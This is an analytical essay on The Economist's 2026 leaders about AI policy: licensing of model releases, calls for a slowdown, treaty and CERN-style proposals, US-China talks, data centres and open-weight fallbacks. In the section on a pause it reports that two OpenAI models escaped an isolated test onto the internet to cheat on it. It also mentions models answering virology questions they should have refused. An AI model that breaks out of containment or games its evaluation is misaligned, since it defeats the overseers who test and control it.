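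A six-month delay is worth much less against biological threats, because defenders may have no good use for the time. Engineers can often fix software within months, but there is no quick way to protect society from a new pathogen, and it may be impossible to prepare a vaccine for one that nobody has made yet. In its April leader, The Economist asked what would happen if defences took a long time or could not be built at all. The July article mentioned bioterrorists but left that question open.

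Hassabis's plan would give a Chinese company that wants American customers a reason to submit its model before publishing it. That would help only if the company cared enough about those customers to wait. Chinese releases continued, and on 16 July, about two weeks after *The Economist*'s article, Moonshot AI published an open-weight model called Kimi K3 (Stout, 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*).

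### The case for fewer rules

Critics of licensing say it protects the companies that ask for it. The Washington Examiner's *The real AI doomsday scenario?* argued that Amodei's approach would put open-source models in "software jail", and noted that his company was seeking a stockmarket valuation of nearly $1trn. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter dated 24 July 2026, defended open models on the grounds that open-source software now supports most of the internet. Microsoft has an interest too, since it was reportedly considering a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, for its Copilot assistant.

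The Economist had conceded in April that limited release would entrench incumbents. The remedy it proposed in July would take decisions on individual models away from politicians, which should leave less room for bargaining in Washington. But it may also give more influence to the established laboratories, which know most about testing and would probably supply many of the experts. Small developers have good reason to worry about tests that their largest competitors helped to write. The paper also wanted research groups and foreign institutes involved, but did not say who would have the deciding vote.

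Delay costs even incumbents money. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told the paper's reporters that laboratories recover much of a model's training cost in its first few months on sale, before competitors catch up. He also doubted that companies would build vast data centres to serve 100 approved customers. The April leader had expected developers to gain from restricted release because they could charge early users more. Both effects are plausible, but Ball's matters more the longer the restriction lasts.

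Other critics thought the government should return to light-touch regulation. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, wrote that America departed "at our peril" from its strategy of favouring innovation. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argued in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that export controls could not stop frontier AI from spreading. The Economist agreed with them about permanent controls, but a temporary restriction can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time.

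The June episode is also the best argument against Sacks's position. America had almost no binding federal rules on frontier models, and its president had just promised that there would be no licences. Within weeks, officials were deciding which companies could use which model. Leaving the law unchanged did not keep the government out, because an administration that fears a cyber-attack will intervene with or without a law to follow. The Economist concluded, "Now that America has started licensing AI releases, it is unlikely to stop."

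### Does the paper still reject a pause?

The Economist's *Should you be afraid of Elon Musk?* (2026), the cover leader of 23 July, appeared the week news broke that two OpenAI models had escaped from an isolated test onto the open internet to cheat on it. This was apparently the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The paper cited the escape as a sign of how fast AI was improving. The escape is also a problem for the paper's July remedy. The models did their damage during testing, so a certificate that a developer needs only before selling a model would have come too late.

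In its leader, The Economist called Musk's plan for a few AI pioneers to vet each other's models "flimsy and self-serving", partly because it involved hardly any institutions. The paper insisted that AI should get the oversight it deserves, and it condemned Musk's fatalism for discouraging others from trying to influence the technology. The leader did not mention a pause.

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. In mid-August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the race already looked almost paused, though there was no formal agreement to slow down and the White House was still working on its plan to vet new models.

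On 12 September Amodei called for AI development to slow worldwide, enough for safety work to keep up, with independent auditors checking the companies. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Progress will still seem fast." Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed that the pace should be slower. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories took nine hours to back the idea.

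The latest leader traced here appeared on 23 July, seven weeks before Amodei's essay, so these leaders don't show what The Economist thought of it. The leaders from April to July neither call for a pause nor withdraw the paper's 2023 rejection of one. The April leader warned that regulatory overkill would hand the AI race to China, which suggests that the paper would oppose a slowdown by America alone.

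The Economist's July argument about gradual change, however, favours a slowdown in development. The paper objected to letting laboratories race ahead while regulators kept the results from the public. A slowdown would not create a backlog of unreleased advances, and it would give society the gradual improvement that the paper says society handles best.

The paper's other objection in 2023 was that nobody could enforce a pause, and some people at the laboratories were now working on that problem. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reported that in November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, might help the laboratories coordinate a slowdown. Rivals could in principle agree not to improve on a given score for a given period, but they would still have to let somebody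 else measure their unreleased models.

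## What international arrangements has the paper supported?

The Economist has been open to international rules on AI since 2023, but its hopes of getting them have faded. In April 2023 it suggested treaties and a shared research body. By July 2026 it was advising countries on what to do if America or China cut off their access to AI.

### A treaty and a laboratory

The Economist said in an April 2023 leader that governments might one day sign treaties like those on nuclear weapons, but only if plausible evidence emerged that AI threatened human survival. It suggested that governments could monitor that risk by forming a body modelled on CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. The body would also study AI safety and ethics, in which The Economist thought companies had too little reason to invest.

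Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the main nuclear treaty, five countries keep their weapons and promise to work towards disarmament. The rest give up the bomb and get help with civilian nuclear power in return. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts uranium or plutonium to weapons, which they can do because the material is scarce and measurable.

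Computing power plays a similar part in training AI. A frontier model needs a huge number of chips in data centres that are hard to hide. According to *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*, an Economist news report of May 2026, those two countries have 90% of the world's frontier computing power. A treaty on training would therefore need few signatures. Private firms own the models, but governments can bind those firms by law.

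Inspection is harder once a model exists, because a model is a file. If someone publishes or steals it, inspectors have nothing left to measure. In its leader of 18 June 2026, The Economist recalled that America blocked exports of modern cryptography in the 1970s, but the methods eventually became public. The paper saw echoes of both nuclear weapons and cryptography in AI. The nuclear comparison seems to fit better before a model is published or stolen, and the cryptographic one afterwards.

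Twelve European governments founded CERN in 1954 to share the cost of machines that none of them could easily afford alone. It runs experiments and publishes the results, but it has no power to inspect anyone, so it is an odd model for a body meant to monitor a risk. The research half of the proposal makes more sense. But an AI institute would need access to companies' models, whereas CERN never needed permission from a richer private laboratory to do its research. The institute would also have to keep some of its findings secret.

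National institutes now do some of this work. In May 2026 America's Centre for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to study new models before release. Britain's institute could not use the latest Mythos in June. An international body would probably have the same problem whenever Washington considered a model too sensitive to share.

By May 2026 the paper's condition for a treaty looked close to being met. *The world must stop AI from empowering bioterrorists* (2026), a leader, called it conceivable that AI could give "a misanthropic loner the power to end humanity". Anthropic's Mythos had recently completed a third of the hardest data-analysis tasks set by biology experts, including some that defeated every human tested. Public models still seemed to give novices little practical help in a laboratory, but in one study 90% of the novices who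 tried could get answers about virology from models that should have refused.

The Economist judged every available safeguard inadequate. Developers can remove dangerous information from the training data, but a capable model may work it out from first principles. Governments can require companies that synthesise DNA to check who their customers are, but they cannot monitor every Petri dish. The paper concluded that making such models safe would take breakthroughs in the basic science of AI.

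This comes close to arguing for both of the paper's 2023 ideas. A treaty makes sense because one careless country could expose all the others to an engineered virus, and a shared laboratory makes sense because it could do basic research that companies neglect. But the leader proposed neither. It said that governments must limit access to dangerous systems until better safeguards exist, without explaining how they would all come to do so.

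### The summits after Bletchley

The summits that followed Bletchley Park gave governments a regular chance to negotiate. At Seoul in May 2024, they agreed to set up a network of AI safety institutes, and leading companies made voluntary safety commitments, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit*. The network slightly resembled the paper's CERN idea, but it linked national bodies rather than creating a common laboratory.

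The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, had "Action" in its name instead of Bletchley's "Safety". Emmanuel Macron, France's president, used it to announce €109bn of investment in AI. About 60 countries signed a closing statement that the columnist Parmy Olson thought would do almost nothing to make AI safer. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) reported that European leaders now put competition first. By the Delhi summit in February 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment, the main focus had shifted from existential risk to AI's real-world effects.

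No Economist leader on the Seoul, Paris or Delhi summits has been found, so the paper's view of this change can only be inferred. It would probably have sympathised at first. In August 2024 it praised legislators for turning from hypothetical dangers to present ones, and its later advice to build data centres has something in common with Macron's enthusiasm for investment. But in 2026, when the summits had moved on to other subjects, the paper decided that the dangers were no longer hypothetical.

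### Starting with China

In an April 2026 leader, *America wakes up to AI's dangerous power*, The Economist wrote that AI safety "cannot be secured nationally" and would eventually need international co-operation, "starting with China". Three weeks later, before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, the leader *The Trump-Xi summit will expose a dysfunctional duo* (2026) argued that the American and Chinese governments should be leading on AI's risks, such as biosecurity, because companies from the two countries were at the frontier of the technology.

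The paper cited the cold war as a precedent for co-operation. America and the Soviet Union made deals on nuclear arms, science in space and cancer research, even though their commercial ties were much weaker than those between America and China today. But the paper thought each leader saw co-operation as a trap in which the other side could foist rules on him, so the summit would probably yield "little besides forced smiles".

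The leader did not say what an agreement on AI should contain. A news report on the two countries in The Economist's China section the same day described three possibilities. The governments could talk regularly and each write their own rules based on a shared understanding of the evidence. They could agree on common safety tests but keep the results to themselves. Or they could share the results and accept checks, perhaps through inspections or by sending information about data-centre activity to an umpire like the IAEA.

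Agreeing on common tests but keeping the results private looks like the most useful step that two distrustful governments could manage soon. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told the paper's reporters that information about a model's safety was hard to separate from information that helped build one. Keeping the results private avoids that problem. Each country would still learn what to look for in its own models, but neither could be sure that the other had run the tests.

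Even that may be optimistic. When officials met in Geneva in 2024, America sent technical experts and China sent political officials, who refused to discuss AI safety until America lifted its export controls on advanced chips. *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* also reported that some in China thought American laboratories were using safety to control the technology's development. A former American official thought China's stated concerns were insincere. China has floated the idea of a pause, which would suit it because it is behind, but the proposal could still be worth taking up.

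Xi's visit to Washington in September produced an "incident line" for AI emergencies. García Herrero (2026) concluded in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that neither government intended to slow down. Still, small agreements like this one sometimes lead to larger ones. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. But they had nearly gone to war over Cuba the previous autumn, and Ding suspects that AI talks will also gain momentum only after a tragedy. Waiting for a tragedy would be reckless if it might be an engineered pandemic.

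By July The Economist was preparing for less than a joint agreement. Early that month it wrote that America would ideally work with its allies on regulation, but that it was hard to imagine Trump giving up the power he had from controlling frontier models. In mid-July it said that predictable rules agreed internationally, especially between America and China, would be ideal, "but time is short".

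Demis Hassabis thought that if America acted alone, the rest of the world would sign up to its system. The paper acknowledged that he might be right. American allies might well accept such a system, since they want American models and have none as good. China has much less reason to, because its laboratories have their own models. An American system could therefore spread widely without including China, the country with which the paper had said co-operation must start.

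### Advice to countries that depend on others

Most of The Economist's mid-July leader, *How nations can secure Artificial Intelligence*, is about a different danger, that countries could lose access to foreign AI models. The paper expected America and China to restrict their models for economic and strategic reasons as well as for safety. Trump had already used allies' military dependence as a bargaining tool, and China had done the same with rare earths. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French model-maker Mistral, asked what would happen if America cut a country off: "Are your factories going to still run?"

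In June the paper imagined a hierarchy of access to American AI. America would keep the best abilities for itself, as it had kept the F-22 fighter. Allies might get the equivalent of the F-35, and everyone else would buy a deliberately weakened model.

The Economist ruled out the obvious response, a government paying for its own frontier model. OpenAI and Anthropic had each raised well over $100bn, and the paper thought no project spending much less would be credible. It also considered governments bad at research that depends on expensive staff and risky bets. Its example was Quaero, a little-remembered search engine that France and Germany announced in 2005 as a rival to Google.

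Quaero is a convenient example. Airbus also began with European governments' money, and it eventually caught up with Boeing. But that took about three decades, and if a laboratory needs even three years to match today's best model, better ones will exist by then. The paper's own history of nuclear weapons provides a better objection. America stopped helping Britain's weapons programme after the second world war and resumed co-operation in the 1950s, once Britain had developed its own technology. A national programme can therefore earn a country better treatment from America without overtaking America's programme. But it is doubtful that a second-rate AI model would impress Washington as much as a British bomb did, particularly when anyone can download a good Chinese model.

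The paper's alternative was to build data centres, which let a country process sensitive data at home and guard against a sudden loss of computing power. Permits and electricity are usually the biggest obstacles. According to The Economist, projects wait an average of two years for a grid connection in America, three in India and Britain, and three and a half in Germany and South Korea. The paper cited a Carnegie Endowment estimate that a nine-month delay, half the gap between Germany and America, hurts a data centre's economics nearly as much as doubling its lifetime electricity bill.

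The Economist reported that demand for new grid connections in Britain rose from 41GW to 125GW in the seven months to June 2025, reaching more than twice the country's peak power demand. The paper wanted faster permits, fast tracks through the connection queue and permission for data centres to generate power without using the grid. It saw no need for subsidies, because AI companies were desperate for computing power and would pay for it themselves.

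That last piece of advice may weaken the insurance. Early in July the paper had recommended making it easy for businesses to switch to non-American models on *non-American* data centres. Washington can put pressure on an American company that pays for and runs a data centre in Britain. The British government could take over the building in an emergency, but it would still need people to run it, and the chips would age. Countries that want a real fallback probably need some data centres under local control, even if those cost more.

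The Economist also thought countries had bargaining power. A big customer gives American laboratories a reason to lobby against export restrictions. Some countries also control choke points in the supply chain. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, South Korea makes memory, and the Netherlands has ASML, whose machines chipmakers need. The paper said such countries should prize these specialisms, but even they could not build fully sovereign AI. It still preferred dependence on democratic America to dependence on China.

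### Open models as a fallback

An open-weight model is the cheapest protection against losing access to American AI, because the American government cannot switch off a copy that a company has already downloaded. If a German carmaker suddenly lost access to the American model it uses to plan production, it could keep its factories running with an open model it had already tested in a European data centre, though its planning might be slightly worse.

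A German bank would be in more trouble, because its attackers may have a better model, and The Economist had argued that being one version behind can be enough to lose. Open models therefore protect better against economic pressure than against cyber-attacks.

Open-source models also weaken any control on releases. In May The Economist said that limits on access mattered especially for these models, and in July it told countries to stay able to switch to them. Both pieces of advice can be right as long as open models lack the most dangerous abilities. But the paper expected Chinese laboratories, which publish most of their top models, to match Mythos within about a year.

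Governments could allow open models up to a certain level of ability and restrict anything beyond it. The carmaker could still fall back on open models, but they would improve slowly, if at all, while the best American models kept advancing. The better the safety rule worked, the less useful this fallback would become. China could have the same effect without any safety rule if it stopped publishing its best models. That is plausible, since the paper expects China to restrict access for strategic reasons.

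America cannot police other countries' data centres, so it also needs their governments' help to keep a dangerous open model out of use. A country that fears losing access to American models has good reason to refuse to help. The Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with a similar problem by offering civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. A similar agreement for AI would guarantee allies access to tested American models if they helped restrict the most dangerous open ones.

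The Economist has not proposed that bargain, though in mid-July it mentioned deals in which AI developers would promise a country the same models that America gets in return for data centres. A developer cannot keep such a promise if its government forbids it. If Anthropic had made Britain such a promise in May, the June order would have forced the company to break it. The guarantee would have to come from the American government and remain in force after the president who gave it left office.
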